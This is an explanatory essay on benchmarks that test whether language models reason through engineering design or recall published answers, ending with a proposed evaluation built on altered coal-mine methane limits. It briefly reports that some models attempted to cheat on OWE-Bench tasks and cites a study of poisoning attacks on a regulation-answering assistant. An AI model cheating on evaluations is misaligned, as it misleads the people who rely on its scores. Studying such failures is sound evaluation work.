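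Guo, Li and colleagues use the stirred tank in *Toward Engineering AGI* as an example of a problem with infinitely many valid solutions. Their benchmark, EngDesign, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It has 101 tasks in nine domains, which do not include aerospace or mining: operating systems, computer architecture, control, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analog circuits, robotics and signal processing.

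A control task such as the tank works as follows:

1. The model receives the goals, constraints and performance requirements.
2. It returns its reasoning and, in separate fields, the parameters or code of its design.
3. A script extracts the parameters and simulates the controlled system.
4. The script measures properties such as settling time, overshoot and stability margins, and scores each against the requirements.
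5. The result is a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100, and a log of the test.

With the limits above, a gain of 3 would pass. A gain of 2 would take about 10 minutes to settle, so it would fail but could earn partial credit.

Each model tried every task three times. The table shows the average pass rates of some of the models, overall and in five of the domains.

| Model | All tasks | Control | Mechanical | Robotics | Structures | Analog circuits |
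|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4% | 35.2% | 23.8% | 63.3% | 30.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 33.3% | 0% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 29.2% | 24.1% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.6% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 33.3% | 30.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.7% | 18.5% | 0% | 26.7% | 25.6% | 0% |

Each domain has 5 to 18 tasks, so most differences between domains mean little. These models are also more than a year old.

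Guo and colleagues then let four models revise their designs on 71 of the tasks, using the scores and logs from earlier attempts. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60 percent. Some of this improvement probably came from having more attempts. In the tank example, a gain chosen at random between 0 and 10 has a 15 percent chance of passing, and ten such guesses have an 80 percent chance of at least one pass. The published consistency figures for o3 imply that, in three independent attempts without feedback, it solved between 40 and 46 percent of the full set at least once. A comparison with ten independent attempts would show how much the feedback helped.

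The researchers also sorted the errors in failed answers from three models by hand. The table shows each type's share of the errors.

| Type of error | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing domain knowledge | 33.3% | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Violated a stated constraint | 25.2% | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Relied too much on prior knowledge | 18.8% | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Invented content | 12.6% | 12.4% | 13.2% |
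| Calculation error | 9.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Relying too much on prior knowledge means applying a memorised pattern or textbook solution without adapting it to the task. The recall hypothesis predicts such failures, but they account for less than a fifth of the errors. The count excludes successes, though, and nobody examined whether models that passed had recalled a textbook design that happened to meet the requirements.

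That could have happened on some tasks. The contributors drew partly on open resources, and the paper cites online tutorials for a display controller and for hardware versions of Tetris and Pong. A successful simulation can show that a design works, but it can't show that the design is new.

### Four stages of designing an energy harvester

Su, Luo and Hu (2026), in *VEHBench*, started from published designs and changed what the model has to do with them. Their subject is the vibration energy harvester, a small device that powers a sensor. A typical one is a thin beam, fixed at one end, with a layer of material that produces a voltage when the beam bends. It works best when its natural frequency is close to that of the surrounding vibration. The frequency is approximately

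f = (1/2π) × √(3EI / (mL³))

Here EI is the bending stiffness, L is the length and m is the effective mass, most of which is often a weight at the tip. The formula shows why a remembered design may not fit a new case. If a beam tuned to 100 Hz has to be 10 percent longer, and the tip weight makes up most of the effective mass, the frequency falls to about 87 Hz. The benchmark allows a mismatch of only 5 percent by default, so the design fails. Cutting the tip weight by a quarter restores the frequency, but it also changes the power output and the stress in the beam.

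The 763 tasks cover four stages of the work, and each of the 12 models was tested on all of them. A program based on standard equations scores the results.

| Stage | What the model does | Best model | Best score | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Decides whether a brief is complete and feasible | Qwen3 Max | 0.574 | 0.428 |
| Search | Improves a design using feedback | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.390 | 0.133 |
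| Recovery | Gets back to a working design after a misleading history | Hunyuan Hy3 | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Selection | Ranks workable designs under a stated policy | GPT-5.4 | 0.887 | 0.887 |

No model led at more than one stage. GPT-5.4 was the best at ranking finished designs, but its own designs averaged only 13 percent of the best known power output, counting unworkable ones as zero. In a separate check on matched problems, success was 26 to 61 points higher when models selected a design than when they generated one. *IndustrialKnowEval* found a similar difference between picking a diagnosis and writing one.

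At the triage stage, models proposed a design in 68 percent of the cases where they should have asked for missing information or rejected the brief as infeasible. This could come from a habit of completing a familiar kind of task or from training that rewards models for giving an answer.

In the search stage, Gemini scored 0.390, while a standard numerical optimiser with the same number of simulator queries scored 0.099. This is some evidence that Gemini wasn't relying on blind trial and error. It evidently drew on useful knowledge, reasoned from the feedback, or both. The tasks come from designs in published papers, and Su and colleagues don't claim to have checked whether those papers were in the models' training data. A model could therefore have recalled sensible dimensions for a beam and adjusted them from there.

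### Good mission plans and failed code

The difference between planning and doing is larger in a harder aerospace test. In the twelfth Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition, in 2023, teams of specialists had to plan a mission in which ships would mine some of 60,000 asteroids and bring back as much material as possible within 15 years. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to language-model agents that could write and run code.

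The researchers asked each model for 100 initial plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged them against 26 criteria written by experts who had competed, such as whether the plan filters out asteroids that take too much fuel to reach.

| Model | Average strategy score out of 26 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.30 |
| GPT-4o | 8.45 |
| o1 | 5.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.10 |
| o3 | 15.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.19 |
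| GPT-5 | 13.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.49 |

The best score more than doubled in about two years, from 9.30 to 21.15. (The paper's abstract gives the later figure as 17.2, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.) The rise was uneven, and the scores depend on the judge. When four models marked the same ten plans by o3, their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 20.7. o1 scored low partly because it tended to write plans as disconnected code comments, which the judge often scored zero.

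No attempt produced a valid mission. The detailed debugging experiments used plans by Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowed up to 20 attempts to fix each one. The most serious errors involved units, such as mixing kilometres with metres or days with seconds. In one example, a program that calculates the path between two points needed inputs in kilometres but received them in astronomical units (about 150 million kilometres each). The program found no path, so the model widened the range of launch dates. A blank line at the end of the solution file also repeatedly crashed the checking program.

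Del Campo and colleagues conclude that the models understand the problem and fail only in carrying out their plans. The evidence for this is incomplete, because a plan that never ran may have had faults the criteria missed. The published debugging results also don't cover Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the best plans.

### Could a model have remembered the plan?

The strategy scores may partly reflect recall. The organisers and at least one team have published accounts of the competition, and two members of that team helped write the study. If a newer model was trained on those accounts, it could have recalled ideas that the criteria reward. *EngiBench*'s open-ended tasks, which also come from competitions, have the same problem.

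On the other hand, a model can derive the main idea from the rules. Each asteroid yields 10 kg for every year that a mining machine stays on it, and a ship can carry up to 20 machines. The number of ships allowed depends on M, the average mass in kilograms that each ship brings back:

number of ships ≤ 2 × e^(0.004 × M), up to a maximum of 100

Suppose a ship waits ten years at one asteroid and returns with 100 kg. The formula gives 2.98, so the fleet can have only two ships. If each ship instead leaves machines on ten asteroids and collects from all of them ten years later, it returns with 1,000 kg. The formula then gives 109, so the fleet can have the full 100 ships. The example ignores travel time and fuel, but it shows why ships should place their machines early, move on and collect late.

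Changing a rule would help separate the two explanations. If each machine stopped producing after one year, a ten-year wait would yield no more than a one-year wait. A model that worked out its strategy from the rules should then drop the long wait, while one that recalled the published strategy might keep it.

### New plants, flights and orbits

Evaluators can also use measurements or simulations to ask about a system that no document describes. An early example is *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues, May 2025). The researchers wrote more than 80 questions about a real plant that applies primer and foam to glass and a simulated factory, along with 20 questions on product design. They asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer.

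GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models overall, scored 1.00 on following a process from one state to the next and 0.95 on effects that spread between distant parts of a plant. It scored only 0.38 on predicting what happens when several quantities depend on one another, and 0.50 on building physical models. The 0.38 comes from four questions, so a single answer could have changed it a lot. All four models are old, and the study is mainly useful for its method. The researchers note that standard fault diagnosis was easy for most of the models and attribute this to the large literature on the subject. A model can still recall a general method when the plant is new and there are no facts about it to recall.

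Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *PilotBench* from real flight data, so the models are very unlikely to have recalled the answers. They recorded two types of light aircraft, mostly flying circuits around an airfield, and divided the flights into 708 segments. Each of 41 language models received a series of recent readings and predicted the aircraft's next position and orientation.

A specialised forecasting program had an average error of 7.01, while the language models had errors of roughly 11 to 14. All the methods had errors of 7 to 10 in cruise and descent, but during climb and approach the language models' errors rose above 13, while the specialised program's stayed below 8. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the language models have a brittle grasp of flight physics.

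The results are consistent with that, but the task is a poor test of engineering reasoning. In steady flight, a model can do well by repeating the last reading or continuing a trend, and the paper doesn't report how accurate simple repetition would be. Even an engineer who understood the aircraft perfectly would struggle to predict its next reading from a list of numbers without calculating.

Heesch and colleagues asked models to forecast measurements from industrial equipment. On simulated data from three connected tanks, giving GPT-4o the system's equations roughly halved its error. On more complex data from an electrical transformer, a full description of the system didn't help, and a wrong description sometimes gave better results than the right one. The models were probably continuing patterns in the numbers instead of using the description.

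*AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines simulated orbits with noisy measurements and written reports of varying reliability. Models have to infer why a spacecraft moved, estimate the size of the manoeuvre and judge whether it threatens another spacecraft. The study tested only open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, because larger ones would be hard to run in orbit.

| Model | Correct on intent | Correct on threat | Logic of the explanation, out of 5 |
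|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.7% | 49.4% | 4.12 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.6% | 59.1% | 4.40 |
| QwQ 32B | 56.3% | 66.7% | 3.73 |

The model with the best explanations was not the most accurate on either task. A clear derivation is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, and a model can reach a right answer through an unsound derivation.

A simulated task can be new and still have its answer in the prompt. When QwQ estimated physical quantities, its median error was zero, but the scoring program could extract a usable number from only 60 of its 241 answers, and 33 of those matched the reference exactly. The researchers suggest that QwQ often repeated values already in the scenario.

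### Current models on practical engineering work

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *Engineering Index* with a score of 73, but the index doesn't measure design ability directly. Accuracy on knowledge questions in science, engineering and mathematics makes up 30 percent of the score, science and general reasoning make up 40 percent, and coding and office-style work by agents make up the rest. If a model improved its accuracy on the knowledge questions by 20 points through better recall alone, its index score would rise by 6 points.

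Tests with simulators are more informative. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) has 47 tasks in which models repeatedly improve a working design. GPT-5.4 was the most reliable of the eight models tested. Two benchmarks from November 2026 cover newer models.

The broader benchmark, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on 26 long tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Five tasks involve physical engineering: three reconstruct parts from drawings or scans, one sizes concrete buildings and one designs an electric aircraft. On the aircraft task, the model gets a working starting design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code. It can test parts and make a few practice flights, but it can't run the simulator that later flies its aircraft in 34 hidden conditions.

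Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6 percent across all the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2 percent. A score of 0 represents the starting design and 100 represents an estimate of what is achievable, so the scores do not compare the models with human engineers. The benchmark excluded tasks that leading models already did well. The models made 112 attempts at the aircraft task in total, and only one, by Fable 5.2, reached 100.

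That success is strong evidence that the model did more than recall, since it had to make one aircraft work in many conditions it hadn't seen. But it doesn't show how often the model can do this, because seven other attempts by the same model fell short.

Cole and colleagues also tested whether access to published methods would improve the models' scores. Five models did every task with and without web search, and search made almost no difference. On five tasks, the researchers also told two models to look up earlier work first. The models searched in 79 of 80 attempts and scored the same as when they had no web access. These results suggest that more documents wouldn't have solved the remaining problems. Recall may still have been important, because the models may already have known the methods they found.

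Models scored 18 points higher on average on the test cases they could see while working than on the hidden ones. In one task, Gemini 4 Argon's program rebuilt two example parts perfectly from their drawings, but scored 0.14 and 0.00 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. A program fitted to its examples fails on new cases much as a memorised answer fails when the numbers in a problem change.

*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) compares new designs with published ones, using 26 tasks on devices that guide or filter light. In 16 of them, the model gets a specification and has to choose its own design. In the other ten, it gets a paper describing a device and has to rebuild the device or improve on it.

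GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score. Its designs for all 16 specifications were valid, meaning they obeyed the rules on layout, connections and operating limits, but only two also met the performance targets. The model met the targets on three of the ten published devices, and no other model did better.

Finding a suitable published design does not appear to have been the main obstacle, since supplying the paper should have removed it. The models evidently also had trouble turning a description into a device that performed as well. The low pass rate for new designs is harder to interpret. The experts confirmed that a valid design existed for each specification, but the paper's description doesn't establish that anyone had met all the performance targets, and most models tried each task only once.

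### Why a failed design says less than a successful one

If a model meets several new constraints in a hidden simulation, it has almost certainly done more than reproduce a document. It may have combined remembered parts, but combining information to reach an answer counts as reasoning by the definition used here. The main other explanations are that the task resembles a published one, that the model got lucky after many attempts, or that it cheated. Cole and colleagues found cheating attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs. Only eight of these had earned any points, and the researchers set their scores to zero.

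A failure has many more possible causes. The blank line that crashed the checking program in the asteroid study had nothing to do with orbital mechanics. In one run of PhysDesignBench, the model GLM 5.3 Flash found a sign error and calculated the correct values, but kept using the old ones in its design.

The way the evaluator presents a task can also affect whether a model solves it. In the recovery stage of VEHBench, Su and colleagues replaced the misleading history with a short summary of the current design, the best design so far and the constraints still violated. On a sample of 36 tasks, average success rose from 50.0 to 63.2 percent. The models were the same, so inability to solve the problem can't explain all the original failures.

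Even the stated time limit can change a model's score. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft task instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour, so a low score partly reflected how early it stopped.

An evaluator can narrow down the cause by scoring the work in parts. For the stirred tank, the model could first state the allowed range of gains, which an engineer can check by hand, and then write the controller code. If the range is right and the code fails, the problem is in the programming. If the model gives a typical textbook gain without calculating a range, it may be relying on recall, even if that gain happens to pass.

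## Combining the tests in one evaluation

Each kind of test leaves some explanations open. An evaluator can narrow them down by asking several versions of the same question and comparing the answers.

The safety standards for US underground coal mines, in Part 75 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, would suit such an evaluation. They are public, and many contain limits that an evaluator can change.

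### Choosing the rules

The evaluator first decides what to measure, such as whether a model can apply the numerical limits in Part 75 to a described situation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends a precise definition of this kind. It builds on US draft guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026).

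The next step is to list the rules that lead to a single correct answer. A rule that only requires "adequate" ventilation wouldn't qualify. The list should include both well-known and obscure rules. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models are less likely to follow a text that contradicts a fact that appeared often in their training data. A test with only well-known limits could therefore exaggerate how much memory interferes with applying altered rules in general.

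An expert also has to confirm that each rule is in force. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a software manual, cited the 2016 edition of an IEEE standard after the 2024 edition had replaced it. A later check confirmed that the reference existed but missed the replacement.

### Writing a family of items

A family is a set of items about one rule and one situation. Part 75 requires mine operators to cut the power to most electrical equipment in a working place when methane reaches 1.0 percent of the air. Suppose that methane enters at 0.04 m³/s and mixes evenly with fresh air. The item asks what total airflow would bring the methane exactly to that limit:

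0.04 / 0.010 = 4.0 m³/s

| Version | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, closed-book | The question alone | 4.0 m³/s |
| New numbers, closed-book | The question with 0.07 m³/s of methane | 7.0 m³/s |
| Original, open-book | The original question and the real rule | 4.0 m³/s |
| Altered rule supplied | The original question and a hypothetical rule with a limit of 0.8 percent | 5.0 m³/s |

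The hypothetical rule should match the real one in length and style, so that only the limit differs between the last two versions. Because the hypothetical rule is stricter, the model has no safety reason to object to it. The evaluator should also check that the altered value, unlike the safety factor of 1.4, does not appear in any real code.

Errors are easier to interpret if the model also answers two short questions, one about the real limit, with no text supplied, and one about the limit the hypothetical rule sets. If 50 rules are suitable, four situations for each give 200 families.

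### Checking the items and keeping them private

Expert checking takes a lot of time. For *MemoReason*, a language model drafted the questions and answers, and 15 people checked them. They had to change almost half, and the whole process took about two hours for each document and its 12 questions.

The checks in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) are a good example for engineering evaluations to follow. The paper uses 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made impossible by a single change. Two independent methods had to agree on every numerical answer to one part in a million. Yang and Wang also excluded problems where a common shortcut gave nearly the right result. In the methane family, the answers under the real and altered rules must differ enough for the marking to show which rule the model used.

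In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing a test's design but keeping its questions and answers private. For Part 75, the evaluator could publish the method and a few sample families.

However, the provider of a commercial model can record every question an evaluator sends, so private questions don't stay entirely private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution. Google's model ran in a secure environment where Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to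 Benchmark Performance*, NIST has also started a programme that tests models on unseen data, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

Evaluators without such a set-up can ask the provider not to keep the questions, and can generate new numbers for each model they test.

### Running the four conditions

Each item needs a new conversation, or the model could reuse its answer to another version of it. The settings, answer format and marking should be the same throughout.

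Asking each question several times can also make a comparison much more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a worked example in which averaging four answers per question, instead of using one, halves the variance of the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the random variation in their answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions.

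An evaluator can check the procedure by running one condition twice and comparing the two sets of results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a test of this kind. Because the true difference is known to be zero, a clear difference between the results means that something is wrong with the procedure.

### Invented results for 200 families

The following results are invented to show how the analysis works. One model answers each item once.

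| Condition | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, closed-book | 160 | 80% |
| New numbers, closed-book | 148 | 74% |
| Original, open-book | 176 | 88% |
| Altered rule supplied | 116 | 58% |

Subtracting one score from another, as Ying and colleagues did to measure losses in DeR², gives the size of each difference. To find out how precise the difference is, the evaluator has to compare the answers family by family. Let b be the number of families that the model got right only under the first condition, and c the number that it got right only under the second. With n families, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

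√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This follows from Wang's formula for paired scores when every answer is either right or wrong. Families with the same result under both conditions add nothing to b or c. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the difference.

For the original open-book items and the altered-rule items, suppose that b = 66 and c = 6. The difference is 60/200 = 0.30, and the standard error is

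√(72 − 60²/200) / 200 = √54 / 200 = 0.037

The difference is therefore 0.30 ± 0.072. The table gives all three comparisons, with b and c also invented.

| Comparison | b | c | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original open-book minus altered rule | 66 | 6 | 30 | 22.8 to 37.2 |
| Original minus new numbers, both closed-book | 24 | 12 | 6 | 0.2 to 11.8 |
| Original open-book minus original closed-book | 22 | 6 | 8 | 2.9 to 13.1 |

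Pairing makes the results more precise. If the evaluator had used unrelated questions for the original and new-number conditions, the margin on the 6-point difference would have been about 8.2 points instead of 5.8.

### What the 6-point and 8-point differences show

The interval for the new numbers, 0.06 ± 0.058, barely excludes zero, but the exact McNemar test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two models, finds no significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. The test treats each of the 36 families that changed as a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12 would happen by chance 6.5 percent of the time. The approximate version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives almost the same result.

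The result doesn't show whether new numbers lowered the model's accuracy. If the true difference is 6 points and the families vary in the same way, a test would need about 385 families to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. But if the new numbers are no easier than the old ones, the result is evidence against the idea that most of the 80 percent score came from remembered finished answers, because even a drop of 12 points would leave most of the score intact.

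The 8-point gain from supplying the rule is clearer. The added text corrected 22 answers, so the model probably lacked the limit or failed to recall it in many of those families. The text also made six right answers wrong. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports the same kind of loss in tests with document search.

### What the 30-point difference shows

The altered rule lowered accuracy by roughly 23 to 37 points, far too much to be chance. The calculation is no harder with a limit of 0.8 percent, so remembered values may well have interfered. But the interval doesn't show why accuracy fell, and the model may instead have rejected or misunderstood the hypothetical rule.

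As in the drainage example, the wrong answers help to identify the cause. If the model gave the real rule's answer (4.0 m³/s in the methane item) in 50 of the 66 families that it failed only with the altered rule, it was probably using the remembered limit. If it did so in only two, this kind of direct interference can't explain much of the drop.

Both outcomes are plausible. *MemoReason* replaced familiar names and numbers with fictitious ones. All nine models did worse, but only 1 to 3 percent of their wrong answers on reasoning questions matched the original facts. An altered engineering rule may cause more direct interference, because everything else stays familiar. *MemoReason* provides some support for this, since models tended to do worse when about half of the details were fictitious than when all of them were.

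Other studies have also found that scores drop sharply when facts are altered. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), one small model's score fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent and another's from 64.2 to 36.0 percent when the premise contradicted what the models had learned. The researchers call this definitive evidence of recitation, but that claim is too strong because altered questions can also be harder to understand.

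*SciGame* (2026), in which models try to discover scientific laws, has a better comparison. Models found the real laws more often in its historical tasks than in a second group of tasks (58.6 against 21.3 percent), but this order reversed when the researchers altered the laws. If the altered laws were only harder to find, we would expect scores to fall in both groups but the order to stay the same.

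### Families that share a rule

The intervals so far assume that the 200 families are independent, but four families about the same limit are likely to succeed or fail together. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times larger on real benchmarks.

If the differences within each group of four have a correlation of 0.3, the intervals widen by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 1.4. The 30-point difference becomes 30 ± 9.9 and is still clear, while the 6-point difference becomes 6 ± 8.0 and could easily be zero. Evaluators can use their own data to calculate intervals that account for this correlation, by resampling whole rules instead of single families. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this and corrects for multiple comparisons.

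The intervals also apply only to families similar to those tested. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. Results for Part 75 might extend to other situations under the same rules, but not to an aircraft standard.

### Patterns within a family

The pattern of right and wrong answers within each family can suggest an explanation that the averages hide.

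| Original, closed-book | New numbers, closed-book | Original, open-book | Altered rule | Likely explanation | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The model knows the rule and can apply a different one | It may be following a familiar method |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | It remembers the finished answer | The new numbers may be harder |
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong | The remembered rule interferes | The model may have rejected or misread the altered rule |
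| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | It lacked the rule or couldn't recall it | Which of the two |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | No single likely explanation | The rule's text may have prompted recall, or the altered item may be faulty |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right | The real rule's text distracted it, or it made a slip | Whether the error recurs |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The answer key may use the wrong edition | The model may have learned an old limit and trusted it over the text |
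| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | It can't do the problem | The question or all the keys may be faulty |

The result from one family is weak evidence because models make random errors. If a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each version right, about a third of its families will contain at least one error. Repeating the questions shows which patterns are stable.

### Choices that can spoil the comparison

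Changing the answer format can alter scores as much as changing a rule, as *IndustrialKnowEval* showed. Yang and Wang asked models to report each problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems, but in 11 of those 12 replies the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported "solved".

The researchers later offered four models the label "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for an explanation. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. An evaluator who asks for comments only on altered rules could therefore create a difference unrelated to memory. Every version should ask for the same things, such as a number, its unit and the limit used.

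A lenient machine grader can shrink the gap between the open-book and altered-rule scores. If it accepts 30 percent of wrong answers under every condition, the open-book score rises from 88 to 91.6 percent and the altered-rule score from 58 to 70.6 percent, so the gap falls from 30 to 21 points. A judge model may also have learned the real limit in training and accept an answer based on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking machine grading against human judgements on a representative sample. For numerical items, a simple program that compares the answer with the key is safer.

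An answer-key error that affects both original versions lowers both scores and leaves their difference almost unchanged. An error in only the altered version distorts the comparison more. If ten of the 200 altered-rule keys are wrong and the model answered those items correctly, 5 of the 30 points come from the wrong keys. Such errors can be common even in prominent tests. Yang and Wang cite an audit that revised almost half of the items in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark.

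**Tool access.** A model with web search may find the test questions and answers online during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes this as search-time contamination. But removing tools can cause failures. In Yang and Wang's test, gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Without the valid versions, an evaluator might have credited the model with noticing the flaws in the ten impossible problems.

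As with *Pre-Flight*, a newer model may score higher than an older one because it trained on items that became public after the older one was trained. The evaluator should record when each item became public and which version of each model was tested, and compare models of different ages only on items that are still private.

### When the distinction matters in practice

Recall may be enough for looking up a current rule. An engineer who asks for the legal methane limit needs the right number, however the model produced it, and can check it against the regulation in a minute.

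Other tasks are more like the altered-rule condition. A mining company might set its own methane limit at 0.8 percent to leave a margin below the legal limit. If the model in the invented example had to apply the company's limit, its score of 58 percent would be a better guide to its reliability than its scores of 80 and 88 percent.

Revised standards pose a similar problem, because a model may recall the wrong edition better. *DSL-Bench* (2026) describes this failure in SysML v2, a language for specifying engineered systems, where models' knowledge of older versions affects the code they write. Stating the required version helps in some cases.

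Models can also favour the newer version when the older one applies. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, all nine models scored above 70 percent on cases under China's new civil code but below 25 percent on cases under the earlier laws. They could identify which version a provision came from with at least 88 percent accuracy, so not knowing the versions can't explain most of the errors. A hint about the timing rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from about 13 to 50 percent. An engineer asking about an old structure should therefore state the date and the edition that governed it.

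Document search doesn't remove the risk. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about building rules, 18 days before some amendments took effect. With each of two large document collections, the assistant presented a future rule as current in one of five answers. It had found the right document but left out the start date. Five questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

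Two rules can also conflict. Suppose one requires at least 30 m³/s of air through a tunnel with a cross-section of 10 m², and another limits the air speed to 2.5 m/s. The first rule means the air must move at 3 m/s or faster, so no airflow satisfies both. A model could recall both rules and still recommend 30 m³/s.

Ordinary test scores may not predict whether a model will notice such a conflict. In Yang and Wang's test, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 valid problems but rejected only 7 of 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. Those 30 problems contained impossible conditions rather than conflicting rules, so an evaluation for this use should add families with two incompatible clauses.

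If no rule covers a case, such as a new type of battery vehicle that gives off a gas other than methane underground, the model has no published limit for that gas to recall, and the standard can't supply an answer key. Experts would have to agree in advance which hazards a good answer must identify. They should also mark it as an error if the model applies the methane limit to the other gas without justifying it.
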